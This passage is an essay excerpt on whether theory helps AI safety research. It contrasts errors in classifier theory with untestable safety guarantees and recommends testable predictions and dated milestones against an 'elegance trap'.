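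The case for theory is stronger in safety if no feasible number of tests can rule out a disaster. An argument about why the disaster won't happen is then worth more than a theorem about classifiers was in 2007, when anyone could count the errors. But researchers also can't rely on those tests to expose a wrong theory. People who trusted SVM theory too much lost a few points of accuracy and found out within a few years, whereas those who trust a mistaken safety theorem might find out only when the system does serious damage.

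Theorists can reduce this danger by deriving predictions that current models can test. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), on the blog Windows on Theory, doubts that safety methods will succeed on future models if they show no sign of working on today's. This is a sensible standard for most methods, though it could wrongly rule out a theory about abilities that no model has yet. *Is theory good or bad for AI safety?* warns of the opposite mistake, an "elegance trap" in which researchers whose theory has had some early success keep extending it long after it has stopped producing new ideas or applications, and convince themselves that it is still useful. Vapnik's bet in 1995 that nobody sensible would be using neural networks ten years later suggests a simple precaution against this, setting a date in advance and writing down what the theory should have achieved by then.
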